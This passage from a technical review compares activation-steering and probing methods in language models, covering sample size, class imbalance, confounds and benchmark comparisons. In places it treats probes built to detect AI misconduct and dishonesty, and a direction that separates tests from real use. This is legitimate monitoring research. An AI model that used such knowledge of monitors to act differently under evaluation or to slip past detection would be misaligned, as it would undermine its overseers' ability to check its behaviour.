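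Sharma and Trivedi say that their method reaches up to 95% steering effectiveness with 50 times fewer examples than the best alternative. They tested different sample sizes on Llama 2 7B, the version without chat training. Accuracy on most tasks changed little with the number of examples, which they take as a sign of robustness. But with 50 examples, accuracy on at least three of the seven behaviours was the same as without steering, so some of the results may have stayed flat because the method had no effect. For preference for immediate rewards, however, accuracy rose clearly with more examples.

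The method also worked poorly in one test, and the paper does not explain why. The test used ten examples to try to make a model's answers to opinion questions match those of particular demographic groups. The simulated step had little effect, whereas the average activation gradient, which had barely changed the answers in the other test, worked best. For Black respondents, the average gradient reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers and the real ones from 2.43 to 0.86, while the simulated step reduced it only to 2.14.

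None of these counts includes the examples used for tuning. Sharma and Trivedi chose the layer and multiplier using separate validation questions, so the method needs more examples than the 50 pairs.

### Whether the effect carries over to new inputs

Hao and colleagues tested their vectors on 540 new questions like those users might ask. Half of the questions offered two opposing choices, and the rest were open-ended. One question was whether leaders in a crisis should centralise decisions or rely on their team. Llama 3 70B rated each answer for the behaviour and for coherence, and the researchers multiplied the two ratings.

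Steering made no obvious difference in either model. There was at most a faint upward slope between strengths of −2 and 2, and stronger steering mainly made the answers less coherent. Adding more examples of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the vectors had already levelled off on the original questions. The contrast set would have needed examples closer to the new questions.

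The same paper also reports the reverse test, in which vectors each made from a single pair of general descriptions, such as seeking control over decisions versus deferring to humans, steered poorly on the multiple-choice questions. This is weaker evidence about transfer because the other vectors were made from many pairs, and a vector made from many general descriptions might have worked better.

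Other studies found that some of the effect carries over. Panickssery and colleagues used vectors from multiple-choice questions to change free text, and Raj found a partial effect on new subjects. Sharma and Trivedi also steered free text with multiple-choice examples, and a judge rated the text out of ten. Averaged over the seven behaviours, the simulated step raised the score from 2.87 to 3.45 in Llama 2 7B Chat but only from 4.46 to 4.55 in Llama 2 7B. These gains are much smaller than those on multiple-choice questions.

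Transfer seems easier when the task stays the same. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, built their interventions from English data and tested them on instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The target concept often appeared as strongly as in English, but the side effects were worse. Responses became less fluent and less relevant to the instruction, which measuring the behaviour alone would not have shown.

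The kind of example therefore matters at least as much as the number. A hundred multiple-choice questions about deception may give a very stable vector that has little effect in real conversations. Three transcripts of actual misconduct come from the right setting, but a mean difference computed from only three examples is probably mostly noise.

### Methods without a curve

The evidence on sample size is mostly about the difference of means. Yang and colleagues have the broadest comparison, with 23 methods that include the difference of means, two forms of PCA and a linear probe. The full contrast set for each concept has 72 pairs. They define sample efficiency as

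improvement with fewer examples / improvement with all examples

and find that it varies sharply between methods.

A method can have a high efficiency by this ratio even if it barely improves the score. A method that improves the score by 0.10 with all the examples and by 0.09 with a few has an efficiency of 90%. Another that improves it by 1.0 with all the examples and by 0.5 with a few has an efficiency of only 50%, although its improvement with a few examples is over five times as large. The absolute improvement with a few examples is therefore more useful than the ratio to someone who has only a few.

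Yang and colleagues also choose one steering strength for each method using the full data, and keep it when they reduce the number of examples. Since Bas and Novak found that the best strength changes with sample size, this could underestimate how well steering works with few examples. Retuning the strength for each sample size would be fairer but would require extra validation examples.

The 23 methods do not include contrastive PCA or ordinary discriminant analysis, and no one appears to have published a curve showing how the steering effect of either method changes with sample size. The previous section's predictions about them, including that strong shrinkage helps when there are few examples, therefore remain untested for steering.

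## Unbalanced and confounded examples

Most of the experiments on sample size used matched pairs, so the two classes were equally large and differed in little except the behaviour. A developer who has found ten cases of misconduct among ordinary transcripts doesn't have matched pairs. The negative class may be a hundred times larger than the positive one, and the misconduct may cluster in one topic or style. Unequal class sizes mostly affect how noisy the estimate is, but confounds bias the direction itself, and collecting more examples from the same source doesn't remove that bias.

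### What an unbalanced set is worth

Let W be the total variance of activations within each class. The mean of n₊ positive examples has an expected squared error of W/n₊, and the mean of n₋ negative examples has one of W/n₋. The errors are independent, so for the difference of means they add up to

W(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

A balanced set with N examples in each class would have an error of 2W/N. Setting the two expressions equal gives the size of the equivalent balanced set:

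N = 2 / (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

The table uses W = 10 and a true mean difference of length 1, which matches the earlier example with T = 20.

| Positives | Negatives | Equivalent balanced set | Cosine with δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 of each | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 6 of each | 0.48 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 of each | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 20 of each | 0.71 |

N can never exceed twice the number of positives, however many negatives are added. Most of the gain from adding negatives comes early, since ten positives and 100 negatives are already equivalent to 18 of each.

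A few matched negatives can be better than any number of unmatched ones. If matched examples' deviations from their class means have correlation ρ, n₊ pairs give an error of 2W(1 − ρ)/n₊, while n₊ positives with unlimited unmatched negatives give an error of W/n₊. The pairs are therefore more accurate when ρ is above one half.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses exactly 5,000 examples per class, partly to avoid bias in the direction. This precaution is unnecessary for the difference of means, because the expected value of each class mean doesn't depend on the size of either class. Discarding 990 of 1,000 negatives to match ten positives doubles the squared error without reducing bias.

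It also makes little difference whether one subtracts the mean of the negatives or the mean of the whole dataset. As with mean-centring, subtracting the whole-dataset mean from the mean of the positives gives (1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋), where p is the share of positives. This holds exactly for sample means too, so both choices give the same direction, with the same noise. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) subtract a whole-dataset mean to find directions for habits such as backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning for another. Their positive averages cover only the passages that show the habit, so the identity is approximate. They then rescale every vector to the length of the average activation, which removes the factor 1 − p. Without that step, a behaviour present in 90% of examples would get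 a vector a tenth as long as the ordinary mean difference.

### Why pooled PCA suffers most

PCA on the pooled activations of both classes can find the behaviour only through the variance between the classes. This variance is p(1 − p)g², where p is the fraction of examples that are positive and g is the distance between the class means. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the classes are equal in size, but 0.0098, about 25 times smaller, with ten positives and 1,000 negatives.

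The larger sample lowers the threshold that the signal has to pass, but the signal is still below it. The table gives the results of the formulas for the spiked covariance model with d = 4,096, g = 10 and a noise variance of 1 in every direction.

| | 10 positives, 10 negatives | 10 positives, 1,000 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between classes | 25 | 0.98 |
| Threshold for PCA, √(d/n) | 14.3 | 2.0 |
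| Cosine of PCA with δ | 0.27 | 0 |
| Cosine of the mean difference with δ | 0.33 | 0.44 |

So the extra 990 negatives improve the mean difference and make PCA useless. Giving each class half of the total weight restores the between-class variance to 25. But because half of the weight is then on only ten positives, the weighted covariance is about as noisy as one from 40 equally weighted examples. PCA on paired differences avoids the problem, because every pair contains one example of each class.

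### Discriminant analysis and logistic regression

Discriminant analysis pools the two within-class covariances in proportion to class size. In the same example, 99% of the pooled covariance comes from the negatives. This helps if both classes have the same covariance, because ten positives provide almost no information about Σ.

If the two classes scatter differently, the majority's covariance gives the wrong weights. Suppose the variances along two axes are 9 and 1 for the negatives but 1 and 9 for the positives, with δ = (1, 1). The pooled covariance puts more weight on the second axis, where the negatives vary little, and the resulting direction has an AUROC of 0.64 on normal data. Weighting the classes equally gives the direction (1, 1) and an AUROC of 0.67. But equal weighting relies on a covariance estimated from ten positives, and in thousands of dimensions the errors in that estimate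 could easily lower the AUROC by more than the 0.03 gained here.

Logistic regression deals with class sizes mainly through its intercept. If the densities of the classes stay the same, the log odds at an activation h are

log(p₊(h) / p₋(h)) + log(n₊/n₋)

Changing the ratio of positive to negative examples from 1:1 to 1:100 lowers the intercept by 4.6 but does not change the direction. An example that had a 90% probability of being positive now has an 8% probability, so a probe with a threshold of 50% would miss it. The ranking of examples stays the same, so the AUROC does too.

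Class weights correct the intercept by making each positive count 100 times as much as each negative. With small samples, they can also change the direction, for better or worse. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) compares weighted and unweighted linear probes on two heavily unbalanced safety datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. On BeaverTails, weighting raised AUROC by 0.4 points on the model that supplied the training data, but lowered it from 75.0 to 72.9 when the probes were transferred to other models. On Toxic-chat, weighting made both results slightly worse. A simpler option is to train without class weights and move the threshold.

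Accuracy is a poor measure for unbalanced data. *PRISM* (2026), which studies models that call software tools, chose layers by average recall across the classes, because always guessing the more common class would have been right up to 99.92% of the time. A probe with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If one transcript in 1,000 shows misconduct, a probe that catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other transcripts raises about 11 false alarms for every true one. In biology, *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) similarly reports that class-balanced probes for two rare cell types had high recall but low precision.

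### Probes trained on scarce positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether extra negatives help. They trained probes on 1 to 150 positives, with either an equal number of negatives or all available negatives. The table shows the average change from using all the negatives instead of an equal number, for the five probe types with the highest AUROC. Recall is the share of positives caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

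| Test data | Positives | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails (1,750 negatives) | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers (340 negatives) | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text messages, with probes trained on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text messages, with probes trained on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

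The theory predicts the most benefit when positives are few and negatives are many. The changes in AUROC fit this prediction for both the emails and the dishonest answers. The changes in recall fit it for the emails but not for the dishonest answers, where recall rose slightly more with 50–150 positives. The gain did not clearly extend to text messages. Extra negatives from one source describe that source more precisely, which may not help with other sources.

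Adding negatives also weakened the regularisation, because the linear probes used a fixed penalty on the size of their weights while the data's total contribution to the loss grew with the number of examples. With ten positives, adding all the spam negatives made the penalty about 88 times weaker relative to the data. Some of the gain could therefore come from weaker regularisation. The study did not test the difference of means or discriminant analysis.

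Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o mini to write more spam based on the few real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised AUROC by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the real ones. Increasing them 10- or 20-fold did worse. The probe most like a difference of means, which compares an activation with the average of each class, got much worse with too much synthetic text. This makes sense because the generator's style is a confound. If half of the positives are synthetic, the positive mean shifts by half of the difference that the generator's style makes to an activation. If synthetic text brings the positives to ten times their original number, the mean shifts by 90% of it.

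A wider study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), tests whether a better set of coordinates can make up for poor data. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on large amounts of unlabelled text, that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as mentions of living rooms. On 113 datasets, the study compares five ordinary methods with a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 features whose averages differ most between the classes.

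The study imitated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one with the best validation score. Adding the sparse-autoencoder probes to the options did not improve results on average at any training size from 2 to 1,024, or at any share of positives from 5% to 95%. The lowest share tested is well above ten positives in 1,000, so the study provides little evidence about extreme imbalance. Choosing a method by validation score was also a problem with the smallest training sets, because most methods scored perfectly and the choice between them depended on a tie-breaking rule.

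### Confounds in ordinary datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues also inspected the features to see what some probes were detecting. In one dataset, the task was to tell whether a person or ChatGPT had written a text. A single feature that responded mainly to full stops reached an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. In three datasets about news topics, a feature that tracked the length of the text reached about 0.99. Ordinary logistic regression also relied on punctuation in the ChatGPT dataset.

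A quick check is to measure how well the suspected confound predicts the label by itself. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) looks for a direction that distinguishes tests from real use, and compares its mean-difference probes with classifiers that use only prompt length or the presence of special tokens. If prompt length alone predicts the label as well as the probe does, the probe's score is no evidence that it detects anything else. The check covers only confounds that someone has thought of, and it can also fail for lack of data. In *PRISM*, all the positives in one validation set came from one of 11 scenario families, so those data could not be used to separate the behaviour from the scenario.

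### The planted-topic test

Xenos and colleagues deliberately introduced a confound to measure how much it harms steering. They took ten concepts from AxBench and sorted the instructions into five topics. For each concept they built two contrast sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. The table gives AxBench scores, which run from 0 to 2.

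| Steering vector | Natural mix | About 90% from one topic |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement from the grand mean | 0.565 | 0.306 |
| Contrastive covariance steering | about 0.62 | 0.543 |
| Displacement with the topic direction removed by hand | not reported | 0.583 |

The skew lowered the unprojected vector's score by 46% and the projected vector's by 12%. The unprojected vector lost more because it was closely aligned with the planted topic direction, with a cosine of 0.849, compared with 0.071 for the projected vector. The method used no topic labels, yet it came close to the version that used them to remove the topic. A small part of the projected vector's lead over the unprojected one is unrelated to the confound, since it also scored about 0.05 higher on the natural mix.

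If the vector has a cosine of 0.849 with the confound, its cosine with the behaviour direction would be only 0.53, even if the rest of the vector were pure behaviour. With a confound this strong, an unlimited number of skewed examples would do no better than eight clean pairs in the earlier example with T = 20.

The projection's success depends on the weight r given to the other classes. Suppose one topic lies at a distance g from the rest and accounts for 90% of the examples in the target class but 20% of those in each of ten other classes. The target's scatter along the topic direction is then about 0.50g², mostly because its mean has shifted, while the other classes' scatter averages 0.16g². The topic keeps a positive score unless r exceeds about 3, so with r = 1 the method could keep the confound as one of its leading directions. If the other classes contained none of the topic, no value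 of r would reliably remove it.

### How many other classes to add

Xenos and colleagues varied the number of other classes for 20 concepts. They always included AxBench's general negative class and added 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 concepts drawn at random from a separate pool of 470. They repeated each draw five times, retaining 16 directions throughout and choosing r for each concept.

Most of the benefit came from the first five to ten added concepts. The average score was 0.811 with ten and 0.814 with 20, so ten is a sensible number to start with. The concepts came from a random pool, however, and choosing them deliberately might work better. A developer who suspects that misconduct transcripts are unusually long or technical could pick classes that vary in length and technicality, since the method can discount only variation that the other classes contain.

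### Denoising with sparse autoencoders

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, tried to clean the activations before computing a direction:

1. Convert every activation in the contrast set into sparse-autoencoder features.
2. Keep the k features whose averages differ most between the classes and set the others to zero.
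3. Convert the result back into an activation and add the autoencoder's reconstruction error.
4. Compute a difference of means or a linear probe from these new activations.

Zhao and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards six behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, with 50 test prompts for each. The success rate is the increase in the share of answers that match the target. They compared the ordinary vector with the best of four values of k for each behaviour, which favours their method. The averages at each fixed k are less impressive.

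| Method | No denoising | k = 1,000 | k = 2,000 | k = 5,000 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 19.7% | 23.3% | 21.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| Linear probe | 17.3% | 13.7% | 14.0% | 16.3% | 12.3% |

With the difference of means, the best fixed denoising setting produced 11 more successes out of 300. With linear probes, denoising lowered the average at every k. The results don't establish that denoising helps the difference of means, but they are too noisy to rule out a modest benefit.

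There is also reason to expect the selection rule to help little against confounds. It keeps the features that differ most between the classes, and a confound by definition differs between them. In a contrast set with a planted topic, topic features would be among the first it keeps. The rule discards features with similar averages in both classes, but these largely cancel out of the mean difference anyway when there are enough examples.

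A person or another model could instead read the feature descriptions and delete the irrelevant features. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on three probes, using OpenAI's o1 model to rank eight features by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant features raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 for two probes and did not help the third. These gains were small compared with what the probes had lost to the shift. Even a relevant feature can generalise poorly. The best feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 on text translated into French.

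### What the remedies cost

Pairing takes effort because each positive needs a matching new negative, but it requires no additional positives. It can cancel confounds that the two examples in a pair share, even if nobody has identified them.

Reweighting can correct a confound without new examples if the researcher knows what the confound is and has labels for it. The choice of which class to reweight affects accuracy. Suppose nine of ten positives are about finance and one is about medicine, while 1,000 negatives are split evenly between the two topics. Giving the finance negatives 90% of the weight matches the topic mix of the positives and leaves the negatives with the precision of about 610 equally weighted examples. This loses very little accuracy because most of the error still comes from the positives. Reweighting the positives to an even split instead would give the single medical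 example half of the total weight and leave the ten positives with the precision of only 3.6 equally weighted examples. Neither approach works if no negatives are about finance.

Using background classes also conserves positive examples, but it requires perhaps five to ten other labelled sets. The target class still needs enough examples to estimate its scatter, and further test prompts are needed to choose r and the number of directions. With three positives, the last two requirements are the hard ones to meet.

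Shrinkage requires no additional labels. By itself it only reduces noise, but discriminant analysis with a covariance estimated from ordinary transcripts can also reduce a confound. In the earlier example, topic has a variance of 10, the behaviour has a variance of 1, and the contaminated displacement (3, 2) is 56 degrees from the behaviour axis. Multiplying the displacement by Σ⁻¹ gives (0.3, 2), which is only 9 degrees from that axis. The correction works because ordinary transcripts cover many topics, even if the misconduct cases do not. It would also discount the behaviour if the behaviour's own direction varied a lot in ordinary use. In thousands of dimensions, the covariance estimate must also be accurate enough to reveal the confound, which is most realistic for strong confounds such as topic.

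## Which method steers best in direct comparisons

Scores from different studies are rarely comparable, so the most useful evidence comes from studies that steered the same model with directions from several methods. In these studies, the difference of means usually steered better than PCA and at least as well as a classifier or discriminant analysis. Some newer methods did even better, but they had more data or more tuning. None of the studies compared the methods using only a handful of examples.

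### AxBench

Wu and colleagues used AxBench to compare eight kinds of direction in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, at two layers in each model. Each concept had 72 positive and 72 negative training examples, and each method had its own steering strength for each concept. The table gives averages over the 500 concepts and four layers. Steering scores run from 0 to 2 and combine the concept, relevance and fluency ratings described earlier.

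| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained direction) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by its AUROC on the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| PCA on differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA on the positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
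| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The methods rank quite differently for detection and steering. The linear probe detected concepts about as well as the difference of means (the gap was not statistically significant), but its steering score was less than half as high.

ReFT-r1 also adds a single vector to the activations, so its score shows that some directions steer much better than the difference of means. Gradient descent trains this vector both to detect the concept and to make the model more likely to write the positive responses when the vector is added. A vector trained only to make those responses more likely scored 0.026, the lowest of all.

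AxBench did not test PCA on matched pairs. One version used only the positive examples, and the other paired activations at random, so about half of its differences were between members of the same class. Neither version found the concept reliably, which is unsurprising given these inputs. PCA also performed worst on unbalanced data. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives to the detection test, leaving about 1% positives. At layer 10 of the smaller model, this lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 0.77 to 0.16 for PCA and from 0.92 to 0.71 for the difference of means.

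The difference of means also did much better at the earlier layer of each model. In the 9B model, it scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31. The labelled sparse-autoencoder feature scored 0.140 at layer 31, so a test at that layer alone would have shown hardly any difference between the two methods.

AxBench's results do not include an unsteered model. When Xenos and colleagues later ran the benchmark on 50 of the concepts with their own judge, unsteered Gemma 2 9B scored 0.17, because some answers contain the concept even without steering. In the original test, PCA and the probe scored between 0.10 and 0.13 on the same model. The two tests used different judges and sets of concepts, but these two methods may have been worse than no steering.

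### Im and Li's evaluation

Im and Li compared four directions in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model on seven behaviours, such as refusal and wealth-seeking. Their setup follows contrastive activation addition. In the multiple-choice tests, they used validation questions to choose each multiplier from six values between 0.5 and 3, or between −0.5 and −3. In the free-text test, they used multipliers of 1 and −1, and GPT-4 rated the responses out of ten. The table shows averages over the seven behaviours.

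| Test | Difference of means | PCA on paired differences | PCA on all activations | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the matching answer, steered towards the behaviour | 71.1% | 53.0% | 53.0% | 56.2% |
| Probability of the matching answer, steered away from it | 22.6% | 41.5% | 44.8% | 33.1% |
| Gap in free-text ratings between the two | 1.09 | −0.05 | 0.24 | 1.65 |

On multiple-choice questions, the difference of means was best for every behaviour in both directions. In free text, it led on four behaviours and the classifier led on three, but the classifier had the higher average because of its large effect on willingness to accept correction (a gap of 7.58 points, against 2.28 for the difference of means).

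Im and Li attribute PCA's poor results to a mismatch between the direction of greatest variance and the direction of the behaviour. They projected the activations for accepting correction onto each steering vector. Positive and negative examples separated along the difference of means and the classifier's direction, but with PCA the two classes differed along an axis almost perpendicular to the steering vector. Their version of PCA discards the mean shift, so an uncentred version might have done better.

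Vector length may be another reason. The PCA vectors had length one and were multiplied by at most 3, while the difference of means kept its natural length. With PCA on the paired differences, the probability of the refusing answer was 64.5% when steering towards refusal and 63.0% when steering away from it. Such a small effect could mean that the vector's direction was wrong or that the multiplied vector was too short.

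Im and Li attribute the classifier's weaker result to the length of its vector. The vector pointed in a similar direction to the difference of means, but they had scaled it to one standard deviation of the activations along that direction, which made it much shorter. A larger multiplier might have closed much of the gap. They also chose layer 13 for all four methods after testing layers with the difference of means, which may have favoured that method. Their results show that the difference of means works well with little tuning, but not that its direction is better than the classifier's.

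### Contrastive covariance steering

Xenos and colleagues tested contrastive covariance steering against six other steering methods in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used four sets of tasks:

- **TruthfulQA** contains questions that people often answer with a common misconception. The score is the percentage of truthful answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones, divided by 100.
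- **AxBench** here means 50 of its concepts.
- **Personality** covers the Big Five traits.
- **Emotion** covers seven emotions, which the model should express in short pieces about everyday activities.

For personality and emotion, the score is the strongest expression of the trait or emotion reached at any steering strength that keeps fluency and relevance at least 85 out of 100. The table gives the results for Gemma.

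| Method | TruthfulQA | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Prompting | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference of means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| PCA after subtracting the negative mean | 79.9 | 0.44 | 75.8 | 78.4 |
| PCA on the target class | 85.7 | 0.53 | 72.7 | 77.5 |
| Linear-AcT | 81.6 | 0.48 | 76.7 | 51.6 |
| Contrastive covariance steering, fixed settings | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
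| Contrastive covariance steering, tuned | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Linear-AcT rescales and shifts each coordinate of the activation separately, at several layers, so it does not use a single direction.

The tuned version of contrastive covariance steering came first among the steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and task. Its lead was largest on AxBench, where it scored 48% to 70% higher than the next best method, but on personality in Llama it beat Linear-AcT by only 83.1 to 82.9. Prompting did better than it on AxBench in all three models and worse on the other tasks.

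Tuning explains part of the lead. Xenos and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the number of directions k and the contrast weight r for each concept, while the difference of means had only a strength to tune. With k fixed at 32 and r at 1, the method still beat every other steering method in 10 of the 12 settings, but its AxBench scores fell by 0.14 to 0.19. They chose the strength that scored best, without cross-validation, so the results for all methods are probably a little too high.

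Another part of the method's advantage comes from its extra data, the labelled examples of other concepts. In an ablation on AxBench, measuring the target's displacement from the average of all the concepts, instead of from a single negative class, accounted for roughly half to two-thirds of the improvement over the ordinary difference of means. The projection added the remaining 0.17 to 0.19 points. That is less than the method's lead of 0.28 to 0.32 points over the next best, so a difference of means measured from the all-concept average would apparently have beaten all the existing methods without the projection.

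This may be because of how Wu and colleagues built AxBench. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples, but the Gemma model they planned to steer wrote the ordinary negatives, so the two classes also differ in writing style. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914, partly by using such differences. If the background consists mostly of other concepts' positive examples, GPT-4o mini wrote most of it too, and much of the style difference cancels out. AxBench may therefore exaggerate how much the method would help with a well-matched contrast set, although it gives a fair estimate of the benefit when the contrast set is confounded.

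PCA on the target class beat the ordinary difference of means here, the reverse of the original AxBench results. Averaged over the three models, PCA raised the score by 193% over no steering, compared with 143% for the difference of means. This is probably because this version of PCA could keep up to 32 components, with the number tuned for each concept, whereas Wu and colleagues used only the first.

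Contrastive covariance steering's lead also shrinks when the quality requirement is stricter. With no requirement, it raised AxBench scores by 404% over no steering, and Linear-AcT raised them by 198%. When Xenos and colleagues required fluency and relevance ratings of at least 1.4 out of 2, the gains were 193% and 128% on the 45 concepts that every method could still express. At 1.6, only 11 concepts remained, and contrastive covariance steering was barely ahead of PCA (91% against 87%). On personality, Linear-AcT overtook contrastive covariance steering at the strictest requirement, though Linear-AcT's average left out a trait for which no steering strength met the requirement in Gemma.

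### Human ratings and long conversations

Xenos and colleagues checked their AxBench judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, against 23 people who rated 296 responses without knowing which method had produced them. People and the judge ranked the five conditions in the same order. Contrastive covariance steering, the new method, scored 1.01 from both, while Linear-AcT, the next best, scored 0.50 from people and 0.66 from the judge. The new method beat each alternative on 58% to 67% of the instructions they shared.

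People and the judge agreed less on individual responses. Their rank correlation was 0.55 for both the concept and relevance, but 0.19 for fluency, where people gave most responses full marks. Of the 296 responses, 202 had only one rater. The study supports the judge's ranking of methods whose scores are far apart, but such a judge might not reliably rank methods a few hundredths of a point apart. The raters also saw no responses produced by prompting.

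A further test used Qwen3 8B and five AxBench concepts, with 30 conversations of 20 turns for each method. The table shows the percentage of replies that were reasonably fluent and contained the concept, averaged separately over the first three and last three turns.

| Method | First three turns | Last three turns |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance steering | 93% | 80% |
| Prompting | 91% | 71% |
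| Linear-AcT | 52% | 37% |
| Difference of means | 36% | 10% |
| PCA on the target class | 9% | 4% |

The difference of means still produced the concept in about half of the late replies, but most of the text had become repetitive. Prompted replies stayed fluent but gradually lost the concept. The final gap between prompting and contrastive covariance steering is about 1.4 standard errors even if all 90 late replies are treated as independent, so it could easily be due to chance. After the first turn, the judge did not rate whether replies addressed what the user had asked, so a fluent reply that mentioned the concept but ignored the user would count as a success.

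### Steering the output language

In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) ran the only one of these comparisons that includes discriminant analysis. They asked models to translate English sentences without naming the target language, so only the steering vector determined which language it was. The score is the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference. The table gives averages over 12 languages and three datasets.

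| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| PCA | 1.6 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Discriminant analysis | 2.0 | 15.2 | 22.7 |
| Difference of means | 15.3 | 23.9 | 22.2 |
| LangFIR | 15.5 | 26.6 | 23.4 |
| Prompting | 22.2 | 35.5 | 34.7 |

Wong and colleagues scaled every vector to length one, then tuned the layer and steering strength, so their results, unlike Im and Li's, do not depend on the vectors' original lengths. Discriminant analysis was nearly useless in the smallest model but slightly better than the difference of means in the largest. Errors in estimating the covariance do not obviously explain this pattern, because activations in larger models usually have more dimensions, which makes the covariance harder to estimate.

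Discriminant analysis lost its small advantage in Llama on another task, in which the model read an English passage and answered a question in one of five other languages. It scored 11.8 out of 100 on word overlap with the correct answer, slightly below the unsteered model's 12.3, while the difference of means scored 20.7. The vectors came from a translation dataset in both tasks, so the covariance correction may have suited the translation task but not the longer English passages.

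PCA had less information than the other two methods because it used only text in the target language, whereas discriminant analysis and the difference of means used matching sentences in several languages. The largest variation within Spanish text need not be the difference between Spanish and English.

LangFIR also needs text in only one language. It looks for sparse-autoencoder features that are active in every sample of that language, removes those that are also active on strings of random tokens, and builds a vector from the rest. In Llama, ten sentences worked about as well as larger samples. This is the most encouraging small-sample result in these studies, but the method needs a sparse autoencoder already trained on a large amount of text. Language is also an unusually easy target because every sentence contains plenty of evidence of it. Wong and colleagues did not publish results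 across sample sizes for the difference of means or discriminant analysis, so it is unclear whether those methods would have needed more than ten sentences.

Prompting scored highest on translation but lowest on the question-answering task, where it averaged 10.8, compared with 13.2 for no steering. The models nearly always answered in English, even though the prompt named the target language.

### Moving the mass of a particle

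No judge is needed when the steered property can be computed from the output as a number. Urquía-Calderón and colleagues steered ShellFlow, a small transformer that generates particle collisions. They wanted to change the mass of the Z boson, a heavy particle that often shows up as a pair of muons, without affecting muon pairs from other sources. The mass can be computed from the energies and directions of the two muons.

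They computed how the mass of each of a million generated events would respond to a small change in each coordinate of the activations. They then applied the Fukunaga–Koontz transform to these gradients, which gave one vector for each of the 200 steps the model takes to generate an event.

Without steering, the fitted mass was 90.6 GeV (a unit of particle mass). Steering at strengths from −3 to 3 moved it to between 62 and 131 GeV, close to the values the gradients predicted. At strengths between −1 and 1, the mass ranged from about 80 to 103 GeV, and the number of pairs in each bin below 60 GeV changed by less than 4% on average. Random vectors of the same length left the mass between 89 and 92 GeV and disturbed the rest of the spectrum more than the steering vector did. As a side effect, steering widened the Z peak, probably because individual pairs responded by different amounts.

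The same researchers had first tried a difference of means and a linear probe on the activations, aiming to generate more or fewer of these particles. Both methods changed the output, but not in a physically sensible way. This is only weak evidence against the difference of means, because the successful method used different data (gradients instead of activations) and had a different goal, as well as a different criterion.

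The experiment also had far more data than a safety researcher would have. About 182,000 of the events were in the Z class and each gradient had 256 entries, which gives over 700 examples per dimension. Three cases of misconduct in a model with d = 4,096 provide fewer than one example per thousand dimensions, so the experiment gives little reason to expect the same result with so few examples. Its use of gradients may be more relevant, since gradients were also useful for vectors optimised on a single example.

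### What a fair comparison with few examples would need

These studies support the difference of means as a sensible default, but the rankings are sensitive to choices unrelated to the direction itself. In Gemma 2 9B, the difference of means scored 0.32 on AxBench at layer 20 in the original study and 0.48 at layer 21 in the study by Xenos and colleagues, who used a different judge and fewer concepts. That increase of 0.16 is three times the gap between the difference of means and PCA in their Gemma results.

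A fair test at small sample sizes would give every method the same positive examples and the same background data. If contrastive covariance steering can use 49 other concepts as background, the difference of means should subtract their average, and discriminant analysis should estimate its covariance from them. The test should also include contrastive PCA, PCA on paired differences without centring, and discriminant analysis with strong shrinkage, since the existing comparisons omit these methods or test weaker versions of them.

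A fair comparison would need to tune the layer and strength separately for each method at each sample size, trying the same number of settings for every method. Any examples of the behaviour used for tuning should count towards the method's total number of examples, as should prompts that trigger a behaviour the model shows only in rare situations.

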